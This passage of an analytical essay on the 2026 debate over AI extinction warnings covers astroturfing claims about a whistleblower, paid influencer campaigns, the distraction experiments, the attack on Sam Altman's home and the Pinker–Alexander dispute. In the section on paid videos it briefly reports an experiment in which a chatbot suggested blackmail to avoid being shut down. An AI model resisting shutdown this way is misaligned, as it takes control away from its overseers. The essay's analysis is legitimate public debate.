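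An idea's ancestry is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, which scientists who detest their politics use every day. Gebru and Torres's point about testing does bear on the danger itself, and it doesn't depend on where the ideas came from. Someone who accepted it would want companies to stop trying to build AGI, which is close to what many of the people warning about extinction want.

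### What critics found out about Coxon

A speaker on a podcast translated in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) claimed that Tallinn funds the organisations of Nathan Calvin, Peter Wildeford and Kokotajlo, the three AI policy advocates who reposted Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. He thought Coxon's nearly empty account and the Wall Street Journal article that appeared minutes before Coxon's posts also suggested an orchestrated operation. Townhall (2026) added that the fourteenth person to repost the thread was Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

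A shared donor is weak evidence of a plot because so few donors fund the field that any three people who campaign on AI risk for a living may well have one in common, whether or not they planned anything together. The Journal article is better evidence, because an exclusive has to be arranged. The podcast speakers thought Coxon had given the paper the story on condition that it waited for an agreed time, which is a normal arrangement. But showing that Coxon planned the announcement doesn't require evidence about donors. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice.

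Coxon's critics also looked into his past. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, found that he received $20,159 from Good Ventures in 2022 under a "long-term future scholarship" programme. Goertzel repeats the figure in his post on the "media-hacking playbook", but calls the exact amount "online gossip at this point" because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. Goertzel also found that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. He links this to advice from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, that ambitious young people should join the leading labs and change them from within. He concludes that Coxon was a believer who joined the labs for that purpose and then chose when to act.

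Coxon has indeed held his beliefs for a long time. He told his interviewer that he is "definitely a doomer", if the word means someone who thinks we will die unless we change course. Readers who thought he was a programmer who had discovered the danger at work were wrong.

The claim that Coxon infiltrated the labs is much weaker. He worked on pretraining for three years and continued after a friend argued that it could be dangerous for the world. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. The $20,159 scholarship he had received four years earlier was a small sum if it was meant as a bribe.

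### The Pirate Wires report

The most damaging evidence came on 24 September 2026 from Pirate Wires, a news site that covers technology and politics. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, two people familiar with the matter told the site that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires also saw an email in which DEY. tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his posts. Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all."

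Pirate Wires also cited one source with direct knowledge who said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. This claim appeared in Pirate Wires' own summary on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. DEY. has also advised Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

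If the email is genuine, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading, because most viewers would have understood "Not at all" to mean that no professionals were helping him. The answer also fits badly with his own account of asking the AI safety community for advice. He could reply that Baier asked about coming forward, and that a firm arranging interviews afterwards need not have been involved in that. His statement to The Washington Post, that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it, could also be true if the firm became involved only after the post.

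The claim about Soares matters more than the email because, if true, it means DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand. But it rests on one anonymous source, and even if it is true, a friend of Coxon's might have told the firm without his knowledge. The Pirate Wires report does not show who paid DEY. or that the firm wrote any of the thread. Coxon is not publicly listed as a client, and neither he nor DEY. immediately responded to Pirate Wires' questions. The firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree on nearly everything about AI risk, so working with DEY. doesn't show which side someone is on.

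Earlier in the month, The Washington Post wrote that people on the right were calling Coxon a plant "with little evidence". Althouse noticed that the paper didn't use the usual phrase, "without evidence". Pirate Wires has since supplied some evidence, and Coxon seems to have had help that he didn't disclose. That is milder than the accusation, because he spoke under his own name and nobody has shown that anyone paid him to do it.

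### Humans First

A more plausible case of astroturfing is Humans First, a group that presents itself as "America First" and staged a national day of protest against data centres. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* claims that a small network of effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded the group, installed conservatives as its public face, and still controls it. According to The Dossier, Virginia Heffernan's reply in The New Republic described the effort as honest coalition-building, in which the activists fostered the group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them.

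In both versions, outsiders started the group, so the disagreement that matters is over who runs it now. People who protest against a data centre near their homes are real local opposition, even if outsiders printed the leaflets. They would still want to know that the founders came from a movement with a different main worry about AI. If the founders also kept control, it would be fair to call the group a front.

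### Paying people to make videos

Safety groups have begun openly paying for videos. The Frame Fellowship, whose closing event the Inquirer attended in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks in early 2026. In return, 60% of what they published during that time had to be about AI's effects on society. A video about automation at work counted, so a fellow could meet the condition without mentioning extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar programme, whose application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

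ControlAI, the British nonprofit whose own channel had drawn few viewers, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube and 1.8 million from sponsoring an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme. Despite the sponsorship, Green told the paper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views.

A sponsored episode that names its sponsor is ordinary advertising. Fellowships are slightly harder to judge because they pay for a period of work rather than one video. When a book reviewer starts covering AI, viewers can't tell whether the reviewer has a new interest or is meeting a condition of a grant unless the reviewer mentions the grant.

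The speakers in Berkeley also taught the fellows how to attract attention. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, so Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder" to frighten more people, and it reached 10 million views. The new title relied on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and may have been defensible.

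In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. He says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He describes a large British study in which the extinction message mostly failed, while messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expects many more messages on those subjects. He compares the result to nuclear power, which he thinks oil companies taught the public to fear, and which he says led to millions of early deaths from air pollution because people used less of it.

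Health campaigns routinely test their messages, and a charity that wants people to stop smoking has good reason to do so. The nuclear comparison also depends on the assumption that fears about AI are exaggerated. Paid campaigns can play down real dangers too, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Ng has a stronger point when he asks whether campaigners hold a consistent position. It is fine for people who worry about jobs to look for the best way to express that worry, but a campaigner who worries about extinction and talks about jobs because jobs poll better is hiding the real reason, and will carry on even if the job losses never come. Some advocates of AI safety have recommended something close to this, arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum that campaigners should open with a subject other than extinction. Campaigners who did so could avoid Ng's objection by also mentioning extinction,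 even if it came second.

### The campaign against the warners

Ng's complaint about people who promote "whatever concerns they think will sway the public" also applies to a well-funded campaign on the other side. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has $125 million, according to Tom's Hardware, and spends against candidates who regulate AI companies or try to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by industry critic Garrison Lovely.

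Build American AI, its sister organisation, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Through marketing agencies, it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. It approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May 2026. A staff member at one of the agencies said the goal was to subtly shift public debate.

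Another discovery came out the week before Lorenz's article. Calvin, the advocate who later reposted Coxon, had received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called Acutus and would accept only written answers. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry. Johnston could find no such reporter. The site turned out to have software for conducting interviews automatically and AI-generated articles attacking critics of the industry.

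The link to Leading the Future was indirect at first. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of those shares came from the head of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients was Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded the super PAC. That evidence alone would be no stronger than the case that Coxon's friends had a donor in common. But Leading the Future then confirmed part of the link, replying that it had not known about the site, that an outside contractor appeared to have used it without permission, and that it had ended the contract.

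Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be enemies. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of those people and acted like a lunatic. He posted a picture of an assault rifle, announced that the apocalypse was less than a year away, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

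This is the clearest deception in either campaign. An account that impersonates the other side's extremists misleads people about what that side thinks, whereas an organisation that pays influencers to praise its position is at least promoting something it believes. The impersonation also makes the evidence less reliable, because a journalist looking for threatening posts by "doomers" could have quoted one that a supporter of the industry wrote. As with DEY., caution is needed, because a connection to Build American AI doesn't show which individuals wrote the posts or whether the group's donors knew about them.

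An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with either group and had not funded them, and in June OpenAI said that Brockman and his wife had given in a personal capacity. Lovely is unconvinced, with some reason. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to set up Leading the Future, although he says he is not involved in its daily work or decisions. In June the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied funding the group. Critics of effective altruism would not accept "personal capacity" as an answer from Moskovitz, and there is no reason to treat Brockman differently.

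### Comparing the sums

| Side | What the money was for | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warners | Persuading elite institutions, over about a decade | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Warners | New commitments to METR, over six months | $71 million |
| Warners | The Future of Life Institute's creator programme | $100,000 a month, planned |
| Warners | Coxon's scholarship, 2022 | $20,159, reportedly |
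| Opponents | Leading the Future | $125 million |
| Opponents | Brockman's donation to Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Opponents | Build American AI's offer to influencers | $5,000 a video |

The list is incomplete, and the two sides spend their money on different things. METR's money funds tests of AI models, while a super PAC exists to influence elections. Over ten years, the side warning of extinction risk has probably had more to spend, mostly on research and contacts with officials, but it seems to have less for direct persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's planned budget for that comes to $1.2 million a year, about 1% of the size of Leading the Future. One month of it would buy 20 videos at Build American AI's price.

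Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against.

### What the money explains

Sponsorship clearly buys an audience. ControlAI went from thousands of views to millions by paying people who already had one. But sponsorship doesn't reliably make a message go viral, as the four shares that the Acutus articles received suggest. Lovely argues that no astroturf campaign could have produced Coxon's hundred million views in a day, because the AI industry would otherwise have bought itself a better image. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks donors paid for the views, but a weaker one to Goertzel, who thinks an organised network launched the story. A well-planned launch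 can attract attention that nobody could have bought.

When messages are organised, people should be more careful about counting each voice as independent. Ten creators who took up AI during the same fellowship are closer to one source than to ten. The same goes for ten TikTok videos about China that one agency commissioned, and for reposts by people who had seen the thread in advance.

Evidence that a campaign is organised and paid for is much less useful for judging whether the speakers mean what they say. One of Althouse's readers asked why only people who don't believe in a campaign would coordinate one. Several of Coxon's critics make related concessions. Goertzel calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" in the same post that accuses him of manipulating the media. The Townhall article concedes that none of its findings necessarily disproves his claims, and a commentator at The Daily Wire, who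 is certain that the launch was "an op", still thinks people should take the concerns seriously.

Funding also can't settle who is right about extinction. Both sides have very rich backers and one side must be right, so some backers must be paying to promote the truth. Donors do influence which questions people investigate. An evaluator whose supporters worry about AI will look for dangerous behaviour, and will probably find more of it than one whose supporters sell AI. Readers need someone with different backers to run the same tests, because adding up the donations won't correct for this difference.

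## The claim that the warnings distract, frighten and provoke violence

A warning can do harm even if it is sincere and nobody paid for it. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, terrifies people who can do nothing about it, and drives a few of them to violence. Testing these causal claims means asking what would have happened without the warnings.

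### The distraction argument

On 31 March 2023, DAIR (2023) replied to the pause letter with the best-known version of the distraction argument. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, wrote the reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wrote that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands.

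They were also concerned about blame. A sentence such as "AI could kill us all" is about a machine and leaves out the people who build and sell it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data. This is a fair criticism of many slogans, but it applies less well to Coxon, who accused two companies by name. Gebru and her co-authors also overstated their case when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the letter mentions propaganda and asks for liability when AI causes harm.

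*Nature*'s editorial of June 2023 described two ways that talk of an all-powerful machine might distract. It could set countries racing to build one, which would help technology firms, and it could let executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

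*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts several premises of the argument that the warnings distract from present harms. It considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment boom and the growing concern about extinction. Even if the warnings added to the hype, that wouldn't show that hype reduces attention to biased algorithms. Companies also worry a good deal about immediate harms because these damage their brands. But the paper accepts that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. Few of the best-known warnings meet all three conditions. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that believing in the larger danger was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

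### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories, all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

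In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and in June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

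| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

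Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four positive results by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the changes of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were statistically significant. The first two are increases in how capable of causing a catastrophe people thought AI was after seeing the headlines, equal to 6% or 7% of the length of the scale. The 0.18 is a rise in concern about immediate harms, whereas the distraction claim predicts a fall.

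Only the −0.42 from May supports the critics. People who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter less if they occurred. After the correction this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and in June the change was slightly positive. The June sample was larger but entirely American, while half the May sample was British, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 co-wrote one of the first replies to the 22-word statement, responded to the study by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed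 his mind more than a year earlier.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about distraction in general, because people filling in a rating scale can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions that set agendas, fund research and write rules.

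### Legislators, journalists and funders

The warnings could more plausibly distract lawmakers than the public. A person can rate every danger of AI as serious, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon for AI has to choose which dangers to discuss. Distraction among lawmakers is harder to test, though, because every government was exposed to the warnings, which leaves no comparison group.

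The claim that the warnings distract from AI's present harms is easiest to check by looking at funding. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of work on those harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings had been in the news all spring, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute also rose, from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

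These figures make it unlikely that the warnings drained the critics' budgets in 2023. But grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have settled some of them before the spring. The amounts also rose during a general AI boom, so money for work on present harms could have grown while shrinking as a share of the total.

Public attention did not obviously shift away from other concerns about AI either. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Narayanan, all critics of the warnings, gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after the wave of coverage. With general interest in AI controlled for, more searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, and with little change in most other topics. This is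 weak evidence, because other events could have driven several kinds of search at once.

Legislators had time for both extinction risk and present harms. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Extinction risk crowded the agenda most clearly at the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The British government argued that other international bodies were already handling present harms. The summit might not have happened without the fear of extinction, in which case that fear took little time away from other subjects.

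*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords thought fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The paper also questions whether a debate led by wealthy countries represents people in the global South, who may suffer more from misinformation of the kind Kenya experienced even before chatbots.

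The claim that the warnings distract from other AI harms has been studied least in journalism. Coverage of AI grew so much after ChatGPT's launch that the number of articles about bias could have risen even if their share fell. Counting articles about bias before and after a burst of extinction news, such as the one in September 2026, would test the claim directly.

The warnings could also hurt work on present harms by creating opposition to it. Merve Hickok thinks the fight between the two well-funded camps has undermined policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Narayanan thinks the people worried about extinction and the people worried about bias have often helped each other since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

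### Do the warnings frighten people for nothing?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editorial, which ended by calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Part of the complaint is that ordinary people can't do much about a superintelligence, so a warning only frightens them.

There is little evidence on how much distress the warnings cause. The persuasion experiments asked people how worried they were, but not whether they slept badly or had lost hope. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings toward AI in their May experiment, but their article does not report the results. Polls cannot settle the question either, because "concerned" is too vague a word.

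Some of the people spreading the warnings do aim for fear. Drew Spartz, the YouTuber who put "murder" in a title, told the creators in Berkeley that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, described telling strangers in bars, airports and Ubers that "we might all die". He said they usually wanted to hear more. That may be true, but some might also have been frightened and not told him.

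Fatalism would be worse for the warners than fear, because people who think nothing can be done have no reason to support doing anything. The experiments are mildly reassuring, since most people in Wilson's pilot became more supportive of regulation as well as more worried, though despair might take longer to set in. In The Argument's poll, most voters who expected extinction ranked other issues higher, which could reflect fatalism as easily as indifference. Asking those voters whether they thought a government could prevent extinction would help distinguish the two.

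The main reply is that a true warning can be worth giving even if it frightens people. *Nature and the machines* accuses the journal of a "serious failure of judgement" for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. Mistaken warnings would worry some people needlessly, but if the warnings are right and influential people have told everyone to stop discussing them, everybody could die.

This reply is good only if the danger is reasonably likely. Otherwise anyone could justify frightening people by inventing a large enough catastrophe. It also doesn't excuse every way of giving the warning. A good doctor tells a patient about an upsetting diagnosis, but she also gives the odds and explains the treatment, and she wouldn't tell someone with a 5% risk that he is dying. By that standard, a speaker who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible should say so, and should mention something that governments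 or readers can do. Short messages usually leave out either the odds or the action.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on the gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company.

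Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document. Federal prosecutors charged him with explosives and firearm offences, and the state charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. He has pleaded not guilty.

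The document is the main evidence of his motive. According to Local News Matters, it was titled "Your Last Warning" and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Henrys, in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*, reports that one section was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The document's writer also said that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example.

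Moreno-Gama had spent time in the movement's online spaces. PauseAI said he joined its forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he joined its own forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after a firm "yes". A Substack account in his name also discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

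His mental health complicates this account. His public defender said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a court heard in July that his diagnosis would qualify him for a programme that diverts defendants into treatment. The FBI describes the attack as planned and targeted. A person in psychosis can plan, so both could be true. Police also wondered whether he had help, and in June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

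If prosecutors are right about the document, the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home with a Molotov cocktail believed that AI would cause extinction and gave this as his reason. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported in April that nobody knew what had turned his online talk into violence, and that the authorities had released only excerpts of the document.

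### The argument over who was to blame

Altman first pointed to an "incendiary" magazine article about him, writing in a blog post hours after the attack that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", as SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports. The article was a New Yorker investigation of his honesty. Mother Jones (2026) called the implied link between the article and the attack unsubstantiated, and nothing in the excerpts from the document supports it either. In the same post, Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

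Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the people Altman had just said were partly right. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and "the doomers", who he said had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). Lehane wanted the industry to explain better why AI will be good for people. That would suit OpenAI, but it's hard to see how it would deter someone who thinks everyone is about to die.

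According to Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he misquoted. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when it doesn't call for violence. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

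The safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that she then had to keep answering questions about a man who, as far as the group knew, had little to do with it.

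The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that industry leaders, including Altman, had said that AI could lead to mass destruction. Gizmodo complained that executives who had spread such warnings were now telling everyone else to calm down. Altman's 2015 warning is as stark as most of what Lehane objects to, so if describing the danger makes a speaker partly responsible for the attack, Altman shares the responsibility.

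### Did the warnings cause it?

One more case supports Weiss-Blatt. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year, and he was still missing when Goldman wrote in April. PauseAI had already expelled Kirchner and his co-founder because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

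Two cases in five months are worrying, but they can't show how often warnings lead to violence. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend. The week before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers". Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have played any part in that shooting. People have also attacked others over abortion, animal testing and many other causes.

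Weiss-Blatt could still be right that the warnings cause violence even though almost everyone who hears them stays peaceful. If the warnings reached 100 million people and pushed one in every 50 million to violence, there would be two attacks, and no survey could find an effect that small.

Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, thinks speakers are not morally responsible for violence they neither urged nor wanted. But he thinks it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, partly so that conscientious people can choose their words better. He suggests another cause, the perception that rich people in the industry stop the case for regulation from getting a fair hearing, and sees no reason to give it less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments. Wright admits that he is speculating about a stranger's mind, but Krishnan's explanation is also speculation.

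Angelo quotes social media users who cheered the attack, with comments such as "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG" and "Finally some good news on my feed". None of the quoted comments mentions extinction, and they could just as easily have come from someone who hates billionaires. Posts under false names are even weaker evidence, since the rifle-waving "John Doomer" account turned out to have links to an industry campaign.

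### Describing a danger and urging an attack

Moreno-Gama's alleged document urged people to kill, whereas the 22-word statement called for governments to treat a risk as a priority. To get from "AI may kill everyone" to an attack on an executive, a reader must also believe that the attack would reduce the danger, that peaceful methods have failed, and that a private person may decide to kill. The argument for existential risk does not support the first belief, because it describes a race between rivals. If Altman had died, OpenAI would have appointed somebody else and its rivals would have carried on.

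Someone who reasons crudely may conclude that if everyone is going to die, almost anything is justified. This is the strongest part of Weiss-Blatt's criticism. Yudkowsky came close to inviting that conclusion in Time magazine in March 2023, when he wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant force by states under an international agreement, which is how the world already enforces some arms limits, not attacks by individuals. But that distinction is easily lost when somebody retells the idea in a sentence.

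Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want a pause or regulation. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and recommends listening to them. By his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored.

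Stop AI's ban on talk of violence kept its forum peaceful, but it also cut off the group's contact with Moreno-Gama months before the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, thinks nonviolent protest has become more important since then, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". By the same reasoning, warnings that include a petition, a bill or a meeting to attend would be better than those that only make a prediction.

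## Answers to the extinction claim itself

A warning can be wrong even if the person giving it is honest, unpaid and independent. Critics who argue with the claim rather than the speaker have to answer several versions of it, some stronger than others. "AI could kill everyone" is the easiest to defend, because a critic has to show that it can't happen or that the chance is too small to matter. Adding "by 2030" makes the claim harder to defend, because a critic only needs to show that there isn't enough time. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is the hardest to defend, because a critic can refute it with one plausible way for people to survive.

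The longest recent argument about the extinction claim itself was between Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and made his case in writing instead.

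### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by knowledge that comes only from observation and experiment. If he is right, "far smarter than humans" is vague, and a system that improves at one kind of problem may not improve at others.

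Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will overtake people. He also defends the idea that intelligence is close to a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns among rats and in comparisons between species. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

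Pinker's record of predicting AI progress counts against him here. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) describes an email exchange in which Alexander was more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker and Gary Marcus by its blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that bigger models would get past such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

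Other sceptics made the same mistake. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) argued that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and cited GPT-4.5, which made up answers about 37% of the time. An objection that depends on AI having stalled fails once a better model comes out. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated what language models would be able to do, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site.

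Alexander's answer doesn't refute the other half of Pinker's argument, though. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new virus has to be grown and tested. A superintelligence might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still need a laboratory, or people willing to work in one. That would slow it down and give others a chance to notice.

Intelligence is also different from power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, the most intelligent people alive must be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Physicists don't run the world, and in Patel's view power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like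 him, built an empire.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity. One reader replied that an AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Patel's scenario could also end in existential catastrophe, because if automated firms came to own and run nearly everything, people could lose their say over the future without anybody attacking them.

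### Why would a machine want power?

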